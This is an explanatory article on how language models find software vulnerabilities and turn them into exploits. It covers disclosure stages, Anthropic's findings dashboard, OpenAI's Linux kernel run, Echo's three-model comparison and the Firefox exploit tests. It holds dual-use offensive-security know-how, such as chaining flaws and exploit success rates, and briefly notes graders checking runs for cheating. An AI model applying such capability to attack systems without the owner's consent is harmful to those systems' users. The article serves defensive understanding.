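# Offensive security uses of large language models and what drives public attention to them

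## Software vulnerabilities, exploits and the place of language models

Offensive security is the practice of looking for ways into computer systems using an attacker's methods. For most of its history, it depended on a fairly small number of specialists who read code to find ways to make programs misbehave. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good part of this work. They find unknown flaws in widely used software, and the strongest models can turn some of these flaws into working attacks. Software makers use the models to fix their products sooner, but criminals and spies can use them too. A few of the results have become world news, while others that look similar to specialists have received little attention.

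Several terms in this field sound more similar than they are, and an invented example is the easiest way to explain them.

### The life of a flaw

Suppose a free software library called Pixmill opens picture files for several hundred other programs. In 2011 a volunteer adds support for captions. The new code reads the caption's length from one part of the file, sets aside that much memory, and then copies the caption from another part until the text ends. In every ordinary file, the stated length matches the caption's actual length. If someone makes a file whose caption is longer than its stated length, Pixmill writes past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

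Pixmill now has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) formally define a vulnerability by its harm to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning that somebody can read or alter data they should not, or stop the system from working. A mistake that showed captions in the wrong colour would have no security impact, so it should not count as a vulnerability under these rules.

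Nobody notices the flaw for fifteen years. On 2 March 2026 a researcher reads the caption code and suspects it. So far this is only a *candidate finding*, a reported flaw that nobody has confirmed. The researcher then builds a picture file with an overlong caption and opens it in Pixmill, which crashes. That file is a *proof of concept*, which shows that the flaw is real and that the researcher can trigger it at will.

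An *exploit* does more than trigger a flaw. It uses the flaw to gain something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code on the victim's phone. Turning a crash into an exploit can be hard, because modern systems have defences that stop attackers from taking many crashes any further. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests at the AI company Anthropic, therefore scores crashes and exploits separately. Other sources use the terms more loosely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes a proof of concept as code that would allow exploitation if somebody ran it, which is close to what others call an exploit. Readers who see "proof of concept" in a news report therefore can't tell much about how close the finder came to a working exploit.

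The flaw is a *zero-day* until the makers of Pixmill hear of it. Official definitions of the term differ slightly. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities, while *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state technology agency VITA, also includes flaws that have no fix yet. Security professionals use both senses.

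On 5 March the researcher writes privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the library, and agrees to publish nothing until they have a fix or an agreed deadline passes. This practice is called *coordinated disclosure*. Some software makers also run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. The flaw then receives a *CVE*, a public identifier that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises software makers, open-source projects, research groups, national response teams and others to assign these numbers. A number can be reserved before anyone publishes the details.

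A CVE is a label that gives little indication of how serious a flaw is. Counting CVEs takes some judgement. The rules advise treating two faults as one vulnerability if they do harm only in combination, but if a programmer could fix each without the other, that is a reason to count them separately. Totals of "vulnerabilities found" depend on such decisions, especially when they include candidate findings that have not been through the CVE process.

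On 10 April the maintainers put corrected code into Pixmill's public repository, and on 24 April they ship it in a new release. One user's photo app adopts the release, and the user installs the updated app on 20 May. From 10 April onward, anyone can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw. The flaw is now an *N-day*, a vulnerability that has been disclosed or patched but is still present on machines without the update. The forty days between 10 April and 20 May are this user's *patch gap*. Other users will have a longer gap, and a medical device that contains Pixmill may never get the fix. Such gaps have done great harm. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had published the patch.

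In June, a criminal group might send out pictures with overlong captions, but it is far more common that nobody ever does.

### Severe, exploitable, exploited

Security staff have to decide which of many thousands of flaws to fix first, and they have usually started with a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw from 0 to 10 on factors such as its impact and how easy it is to exploit. For the system's current versions, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or above "critical".

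The base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to US federal civilian agencies, emphasized this omission and reported that attackers had publicly exploited under 4% of catalogued vulnerabilities. Many of those rated "critical" were so complex that nobody had seen them exploited outside a laboratory. Meanwhile, some of the most damaging attacks had combined several vulnerabilities rated "medium" or even "low", using one to get a foothold and the next to gain more control, a practice known as chaining. Of the vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit, they used 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. These figures predate language models that could help with exploitation.

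CISA maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Its guide to the catalogue, *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, says that a flaw must have a CVE identifier, a clear remedy such as an update, and reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in the wild. The guide distinguishes "exploitable" from "exploited". How exploitable a flaw is depends on how easily an attacker could take advantage of it, including whether it can be reached over a network, whether a proof of concept is public, how much skill the attack needs, and whether the attack can spread between machines by itself. A flaw counts as exploited if there is reliable evidence of an actual attempt to exploit it, even if the attempt failed or targeted a decoy machine. Scanning, research and proofs of concept do not count.

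Severity, difficulty of exploitation and known exploitation can therefore vary independently. The Pixmill flaw might score 8.8 because an attacker who succeeded could take over a phone. It might still be hard to exploit, since many phones open pictures inside a confined process that the attacker would also have to escape. And it might be absent from the catalogue because nobody has tried to exploit it or because nobody has detected the attacks. Absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that a flaw is not being exploited, because a flaw needs both a CVE and a remedy to be listed, however many people are attacking it.

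US policy has moved further from the score. In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced its earlier order with one that ranks repairs by whether the machine is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control a successful exploit would give. One reason CISA gave was that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies have three days to fix flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors, and must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch was applied. The deadlines take full effect from about 7 December 2026.

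### Testing, crime and espionage

People with very different purposes may scan for the same weakness and run identical exploit code. A bank may hire a firm to break into its network and report how it was done. A researcher may take apart a copy of a browser on a private machine and send the results to its maker. A criminal gang wants the bank's money, and an intelligence service wants somebody's correspondence.

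Legitimate and malicious uses of exploits differ mostly in permission. CISA's definition of active exploitation requires that somebody ran malicious code on a system without its owner's consent. This test works well after the event, when investigators know whose machine it was, but much less well for anyone who sees only the code or a request for help in writing it. A request to show that a flaw is serious reads the same whether it comes from a maintainer or a thief posing as one. Specialists call this *dual use*, and it also applies to training the models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing software.

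Publishing a proof of concept is harder to judge than breaking into a system. A researcher who posts one has attacked nobody and may have helped others check their systems, but CISA notes that a public proof of concept can also make an attack more likely.

### What machines did before

Programs that look for flaws in other programs are much older than language models, and they come in two main kinds. *Static analysis* examines code without running it. A typical tool checks the code against fixed rules, such as requiring a length check before every copy into memory, and prints a warning wherever the code seems to break one. *Fuzzing* runs the program on large amounts of random or partly random input and watches for crashes.

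The idea behind fuzzing goes back at least to the 1950s, when programmers tested their programs with discarded punch cards, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). The name dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed random bytes to the Unix operating system's standard command-line tools, and about a third crashed or hung. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, treats that experiment as the baseline that three decades of later work tried to improve on. The main improvement was feedback. A modern fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and modifies those to create the next inputs.

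Fuzzing works very well. OSS-Fuzz, a service that has run fuzzers on open-source projects since 2016, has reported tens of thousands of bugs, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026). Full automation also predates language models. In a 2016 contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, machines found and exploited vulnerabilities on their own, according to *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026).

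Pixmill's flaw could still escape all these checks. Suppose each picture file ends with a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, and Pixmill rejects any file whose checksum is wrong. Nearly every random change makes the checksum wrong, so the fuzzer's files never reach the caption code. The static analyser flagged the faulty line along with four hundred others, and nobody had time to go through them. Real flaws can be as hard to find. Carlini and colleagues describe a sixteen-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. It appears only when a frame contains far more slices than any normal video uses, and fuzzers and human reviewers had both missed it.

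### What a language model adds

A language model works more like the researcher did. It reads the caption routine, including the comments and the names the programmer chose, and can often work out from these what the code was meant to do. It guesses that the stated length and the real length might differ. To test this, it writes a picture file with a correct checksum and opens it in Pixmill. If Pixmill doesn't crash, the model reads the output, changes the file or drops the idea, and tries again. At the end it writes a report. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar sequence for a typical run of Mythos Preview. They say that the model worked in a sealed environment without internet access and could also conclude that there was no bug to report.

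A language model's guess that code contains a flaw may be wrong, and earlier models' guesses often were. Testing can confirm a guess, but some flaws are easier to test for than others. When a program accesses memory that it should not, a checking tool can stop it immediately, which confirms the flaw. A flaw that lets one customer see another's photographs may not trigger any alert, so somebody has to judge whether the program's behavior violates its owner's rules.

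By itself, a language model only takes in and produces text. To open a file or run a program, it needs other software to carry out its commands and return the results. An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results. Xu and colleagues stress that the model is a core component of the agent but not the whole of it. The surrounding software, called the *harness*, gives the model its tools, divides up the work and checks the output.

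Harnesses vary in complexity. For their Windows tests, Xiao and colleagues used a small one with a command line, a text editor and a few convenience scripts. They reran each submission on a fresh machine and had a second model look for signs of cheating. The Mythos Preview harness assigned many copies of the model to different files in the same project, then used another agent to separate serious reports from trivial ones. A published result therefore depends on the harness and the computing budget as well as the model. When two companies report different results for two models, the models may explain only part of the difference.

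### From 2024 to late 2026

- In 2024 Fang and colleagues published work on agents that Xu and colleagues cite as evidence that such systems can automate a whole chain of attack.
- In autumn 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent found its first real-world vulnerability, in the database library SQLite, where existing fuzzing had missed it, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, an account by a company that tests AI models for security.
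- In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, with no agent or harness around it, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel amid a great many false reports.
- In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, autonomous systems detected most of the flaws that the organisers had planted.
- By late 2025, Irregular reports, OpenAI's Aardvark was finding flaws that earned CVEs and Google DeepMind's CodeMender was contributing security fixes to public projects.
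- In March 2026 Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks.
- On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write exploits as well as find flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations.
- Later that month the UK government's testers, in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, judged it a step up from earlier models, using simulated multi-step attacks where their first tests in 2023 had relied on chat.
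- In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues showed Mythos Preview turning recent patches for Firefox and Windows into working exploits, some of them within hours.
- In the same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use.
- On 9 November 2026 the company brought out the current versions, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

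## Finding vulnerabilities with language models

When a company announces that its model has found ten thousand flaws, the figure may refer to suspected flaws or proven ones. These are very different, because most of the work comes after the model's first guess.

### From candidate to fix

A candidate finding is *confirmed* when a person or an independent test has reproduced it and shown that the vulnerability is real. It is *disclosed* when the maintainers receive a report of it, usually in private and well before the public learns of it. It is *fixed* when the maintainers release corrected code. The stages do not always happen in this order, since some companies send candidates to maintainers before anyone has confirmed them.

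Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard that counts its findings in open-source software by stage. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Crashes and suspected vulnerabilities, before any review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
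| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 without one |
| Fixed | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

Not every row is a subset of the one before it, because most of the disclosed findings never went through an outside firm. Anthropic warns that these findings may include false alarms. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings that had not gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. Some were waiting because the firms and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report them.

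The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate is hard to extend to the other 31,590. The reviewed candidates are not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look severe. The rate also counts as valid any bugs that somebody else had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to appear.

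Even the disclosed total can fall. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals were lower in November than in October, mainly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate the company's own. Counting CVEs instead would not solve the problem, because one FreeBSD finding on the dashboard is listed under two CVE numbers.

News reports often lose these distinctions. In May 2026 The Next Web ran a story titled *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, but the article called them candidates of high or critical severity. Reviewers had validated 1,726 of them and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, and maintainers had fixed 97. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* gave the same total, called the findings vulnerabilities, and credited them to Anthropic and its partners.

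Fadilpašić (2026) similarly overstated OpenAI's work on Linux in November 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which an automated system validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them. Fadilpašić reported this as "found and patched" in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. A generated patch is only a proposal until the maintainers accept it, and it may not work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write patches for six serious flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved.

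### How a search works

In the search that produced Mythos Preview's first results, Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only lists constants would get a 1, while code that handles logins or reads data from the internet might get a 5. Agents then worked through the files from the highest rating down, testing their guesses as they went. Anthropic reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 also looked at past fixes and searched for places where the same mistake remained.

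Most runs find nothing important, so a search needs many of them. Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and got several dozen findings for under $20,000 in total. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so a fair cost per flaw has to include the failed runs. The figure of roughly $1,280 per Linux flaw in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) does include them, because it is an average based on the $1.2 million OpenAI spent on the whole run.

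When many agents work on the same code, they often report the same flaw. One faulty line can crash a program in several places, and two agents may describe the same mistake so differently that the reports look unrelated. Giving each agent its own file reduces duplicates, but Anthropic's revised totals show that some remain when the reports are sent out.

The last and slowest step is human review. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce each finding, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by early October, people had been able to review about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. By 2 November, the company had added several thousand more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

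### Crashes and broken rules

Memory errors are easy to confirm because a checking tool catches them as they happen. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them partly for this reason. They report that Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. Most were probably not security flaws, since the model's search of Firefox yielded 22 vulnerabilities.

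The tool works because its rule applies to every program. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as never touching memory that belongs to something else, from properties that only one program has to satisfy, such as letting each voter vote once. Checks for crashes cover only universal properties, and most bugs in most programs never cause a crash, according to a software-testing lecture from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

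A *logic bug* occurs when a program breaks a rule it is meant to follow, called an *invariant*, but otherwise works normally. Suppose Pixmill, a photo-sharing program, is supposed to remove the location from a photograph before the user shares it, but fails to do so if the user has rotated the picture. The program runs without errors and the shared file opens normally. A checking tool can't detect the bug without the rule that the location should be removed, and often nobody has written such rules down.

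Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, tested whether language models can find logic bugs without such oracles. Pogorelec (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs made public between 2016 and 2026, nine in the database library SQLite and the rest in image and compression libraries. They gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model had to work out the invariant itself in the blind trials, while the researchers told it the invariant in the informed trials.

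The model tried four methods. In agentic code review, it read the code and tested suspected bugs. In informal correctness proofs, it reasoned about whether the code always followed the rule. It also helped direct a fuzzer and worked with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead the program down each path. The model had three attempts at each bug with each method.

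| Method | Bugs rediscovered, blind | Bugs rediscovered, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The jump from the blind to the informed column suggests that the hardest part of finding a logic bug is knowing what the program should do. Once the model had the rule the code should follow, it could nearly always find where the code broke it. Newer models are also better at inferring the rule. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

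Logic bugs are harder to confirm in ordinary use than in this test. To score an answer, the researchers ran the model's input through the old and corrected versions of the program and checked whether the outputs differed. An unknown bug has no corrected version to compare against, so someone who understands the program has to decide whether its behaviour is wrong. The researchers also had to assume that a model whose input worked had understood the bug, even though each run could submit up to 1,000 inputs.

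The 21 bugs were already public, so a model's training data could have included descriptions of some of them. Training data can't explain the results of a separate round of tests, in which the team found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security project Caliptra and a part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before running them.

### The main results and their stages

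DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws for its contestants to find, so the total was known. Irregular reports that the finalists' systems detected 86% of the planted vulnerabilities in the 2025 final, up from 37% a year earlier. Nearly every other result in the field is a count of flaws found in software where the total is unknown. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, though, so the 86% rate can't be assumed to hold for a real browser or operating system.

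By late 2025 the public tracker for Google's Big Sleep listed more than 70 vulnerabilities in projects including SQLite, FFmpeg and the file-transfer tool curl. Irregular also reports that Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes in six months, all accepted by the projects they were written for.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the flaws were previously unknown and that the model needed little or no prompting. SC Media's *Anthropic: Latest Claude model finds more than 500 vulnerabilities* (2026) described them as validated, which places them at the confirmed stage. The search showed that the model could find many serious flaws in well-tested code, but it gave little information about logic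 bugs because it targeted memory corruption, the kind of flaw that tools can confirm most easily.

Mozilla's result is stronger evidence, because Mozilla assessed and fixed the flaws in its own product. Using Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. Some of the increase may have come from a longer or better organised search. Microsoft also reported large numbers internally. A ProPublica investigation, republished by Techdirt in August 2026, describes a slide in which Microsoft credited Mythos with finding 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in its collaboration software SharePoint in April. The slide was for Microsoft's own engineers, who had little reason to flatter Anthropic. A manager had just said yes when one of them asked whether the model lived up to the hype.

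The same model found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl. SecurityWeek reports that experts disagreed about whether the model had failed or curl was in very good condition. The count can't settle this, since nobody knows how many flaws curl still had. Mozilla's count of 271 is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a strong model, a browser with many flaws, or both.

OpenAI's Linux run produced the largest set of flaws confirmed by a demanding test. The test was a working exploit, which leaves little doubt that a flaw is real. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), drawing on a report by Axios, says the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator-level access. The 948 are *local privilege escalation* flaws, which let someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of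 it. Some of the flaws may not have been new, however, since people were publicly discussing a third of them, according to Fadilpašić's article.

The number of CVEs fixed per Linux kernel release has also risen. It stayed near 500 for several years and has since climbed to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026), which attributes the increase to bugs found with AI. The count comes from the kernel's public records rather than from AI companies, and it covers flaws that have been disclosed and fixed.

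Anthropic's 29,000 is the largest of these numbers and was taken earliest in the process. It counts candidates, most of which nobody had reviewed. Mozilla's count of 271 is about a hundred times smaller, but it includes only flaws that had gone through every stage.

### Three models and the same code

If several models searched the same program and all reported the same flaws, there might be few left to find. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which the security company Echo gave three widely used software packages to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. All three models had the same harness, code version and validation process.

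Together, the three models produced 446 reports. Echo removed duplicates, false positives, flaws that no attacker could reach, and behaviour that the packages' documentation already described, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

Mythos had the most validated findings overall but led on only some projects. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most on one project, and GLM-5.3 found valid issues that both other models missed. The hunt cost about $303 with Mythos, compared with about $52 for the other two models combined ($30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3).

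So little overlap suggests that many flaws remain. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If a second catch contains mostly the same marked fish as the first, the lake is probably small, and if nearly every fish is new, there must be many more. One standard formula gives a lower estimate for the number of unseen items from the number found exactly once (*f*₁) and exactly twice (*f*₂) in *t* searches:

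unseen ≈ ((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

For Echo's figures, the estimate is (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167 missed issues, which is more than the three models found.

The estimate is fragile because it assumes that every issue is real and that the searches are independent. Echo describes the 121 issues as "potential", and the 100 that only one model reported are probably more likely to be mistakes. If half of those 100 were false, the same formula would give about 42 unseen issues instead of 167. The estimate could also be too low if models trained on similar text share blind spots, because their findings would then overlap more than those of independent searches. Three packages are also a small sample.

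The test also does not prove that the models are good at finding different flaws, because the same model can find different flaws each time it runs, as the thousand runs on OpenBSD showed. Mitchell gives no figures for repeated runs of a single model, so part of the difference between the three models' results may be due to chance. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, concludes that a defender using one model may never see the flaw an attacker finds with another. That would be true whether the difference came from the models or from chance.

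The models' severity ratings also differed. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour rather than a vulnerability. After testing, Echo rated it low. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and automated tests with proofs of concept confirmed 31 of those as high. Anthropic had better results with Mythos Preview. Outside experts gave the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. Those reports came from a process that had already selected the most severe findings, which may explain some of the difference.

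No amount of searching can show that a program has no flaws left, but a mathematical proof can do so for the properties it covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. They still depend on somebody stating the right properties, so an unwritten rule remains as much of a problem as it is in the search for logic bugs.

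### Do models find different kinds of flaw?

Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that a Google analysis published in September 2026 found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely to enable *remote code execution*. This lets an attacker remotely run their own code on someone else's machine, and is one of the worst things a flaw can allow.

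The finding could mean that language models are especially good at spotting dangerous flaws, but it could also result from how people use them. Carlini and colleagues ranked files so that agents first searched code that reads data from the internet, where remotely exploitable flaws are likely to be. They also preferred memory errors, some of which let an attacker run code. Most of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are for memory errors, though the list also includes login bypasses and ways to forge digital certificates. If human researchers searched the same files for the same kinds of error, their results might look much more like the models'.

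A fair comparison would give people and models the same code and the same goal. Until somebody does this on a large scale, Google's result is best read as a description of the additional flaws that AI is finding. Why these flaws are more dangerous hardly matters to the people who have to repair them.

### Who found it?

Vulnerabilities described as "found by AI" are sometimes found by a model working almost alone. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found almost all of its vulnerabilities without human help after the first instruction. People at Anthropic had still chosen OpenBSD, built the harness and paid for a thousand runs. It seems reasonable to credit the model anyway, just as a person who searched a building because a manager had pointed it out would get credit for what they found there. But the choice of target affects what the result proves, since a model that finds a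 flaw in a chosen file has shown less than one that finds it somewhere in an entire operating system.

Credit for Sean Heelan's discovery in the Linux kernel is harder to assign. OpenAI's o3 wrote the report that described the flaw, but Irregular puts the ratio of good reports to bad at roughly 1 to 50, so somebody had to recognise the good one. If a model makes enough guesses, one may well be right, and much of the skill is then in sorting them. Heelan and the model both seem to deserve credit. The human share of this work has shrunk as models have improved and harnesses have taken over more of the checking.

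Opus 4.6 had access to fuzzers, an older type of bug-finding tool, when it found its 500 flaws, according to SC Media. If a model decides where to point a fuzzer and the fuzzer produces the crash, the discovery depends on both, much as it would if a human researcher had used the fuzzer.

Different models may also do different parts of the job. Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but could almost never exploit them, and Mythos Preview later wrote working exploits for them. "Mythos hacked Firefox" would fairly describe the exploits in that test, but not the discovery of the flaws. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of the browser. Sometimes outsiders can't tell which system was responsible. SecurityWeek reported a surge in the flaws detected in Google's Chrome but could not establish whether it came from Mythos, Google's own AI tools or both.

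Two teams may also find the same flaw independently, in which case adding their totals counts it twice. CVE-2026-4890 lets an attacker hang dnsmasq, a small program that provides network services. It appears on Anthropic's dashboard, and it-daily's *Tracking down security vulnerabilities* lists it among the flaws that OpenAI says its Daybreak initiative helped to discover. Both companies may be right.

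Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks such coincidences are now normal. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* quotes him as telling bug reporters that if they found something with AI, "100 other people also found it with AI". The models in Echo's test hardly ever agreed, but that test compared three models on three packages, while a very large number of people examine the Linux kernel, many of them presumably using the same few models. With enough searches, even flaws that any single run would probably miss will turn up more than once.

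## From a known flaw to a working exploit

Working exploits, like those in OpenAI's Linux run, are much harder to produce than bug reports. But by October 2026, AI agents had helped build attacks that took over a computer when its user opened a web page in an ordinary copy of Chrome.

### Four rungs

An attacker must take four steps to turn a flaw into real harm: *triggering* the flaw, *controlling* its effect, building a *working exploit*, and carrying out an *attack on a real victim*.

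In Pixmill, the invented picture library, the overlong caption triggers the flaw but only crashes the photo app. To control the program, the attacker must choose what the caption overwrites. A working exploit uses that control to do something forbidden, such as copying the phone's messages, despite any defences that are switched on. Attacking a real victim also requires finding people who still run the old version, getting them to open the picture, and avoiding detection.

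Turning a flaw into a full exploit takes many steps, and many flaws never get past the first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that scores 16 separate abilities on the way to a full exploit. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. It produced 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, but gained full control over what the program did next on only ten targets. A single flaw often permits just one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of memory. Modern defences make one such action nearly useless, so attackers chain flaws together. Nearly a dozen of the model's Linux exploits combined two to four flaws. The model also found many Linux flaws that it could trigger over a network, but after several thousand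 scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely.

A crash can also be more serious than it looks. The same researchers describe a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that they might have dismissed after reading the code, because a standard defence should have blocked any exploit. But the defence did not cover that code, and Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that lets a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server.

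A laboratory exploit is weak evidence about real attacks because the tester knows which version the target runs and can retry after every failure, while a criminal may get only one chance. A real attack also doesn't prove that anyone wrote an exploit, since a stolen password is often enough to get in.

### The Firefox test

The best-known figure for exploit writing comes from a test that began as a side experiment. In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox flaws it had found and asked it to write exploits. It produced two in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. The researchers called the exploits "crude" because the test left out Firefox's *sandbox*, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic said in a companion post that Claude was not yet writing exploits that combined several flaws to escape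 a browser.

A month later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview as a formal test, described in the system card that reports on the model's abilities and risks. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, and again there was no sandbox. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and made five attempts starting from each group, 250 in total. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which a web page's code should never be able to do.

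Carlini and colleagues report working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%) and partial control in 29 more. Almost all of the 181 successful runs relied on the same two flaws, according to the system card. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* described the result as "181 usable attacks", which sounds like 181 different ways into Firefox.

Anthropic then removed the crashes caused by those two flaws and ran the test again. Complete successes fell to 4.4% of runs, which would be 11 of 250, according to *Firefox 147*, an outside web page that transcribes the system card's charts. The page's figures for the original test match the counts that Carlini and colleagues published, which is a reason to trust its figures for the second test too. Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control over the effect of a crash about as often, in 84.0% of runs before and 85.2% after, but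 without the two flaws it had used most, it could seldom turn that control into an exploit.

Anthropic's explanation is that choosing the right flaw was part of the task. The model had to work out which of many crashes could be exploited, and runs that started from different crashes independently settled on the same two flaws. Overall, the model used four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better once the two flaws were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had also recognised them as promising but had wasted its attempts because it couldn't exploit them.

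This is a reasonable defence of the 72.4% figure as a measure of how reliably the model can break into one program when given a choice of flaws, since an attacker needs only one that works. The figure is far too high as an estimate of how often Mythos Preview can exploit any given crash. The 4.4% figure is probably a better estimate, though it may be too low because some of the remaining crashes may be impossible to exploit. Anthropic continued to use the test for later models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

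### Starting from a patch

Firefox 147 was already out of date when Mythos Preview attacked it, but many people run outdated software. Their risk depends partly on how quickly somebody can turn a newly published fix into an exploit.

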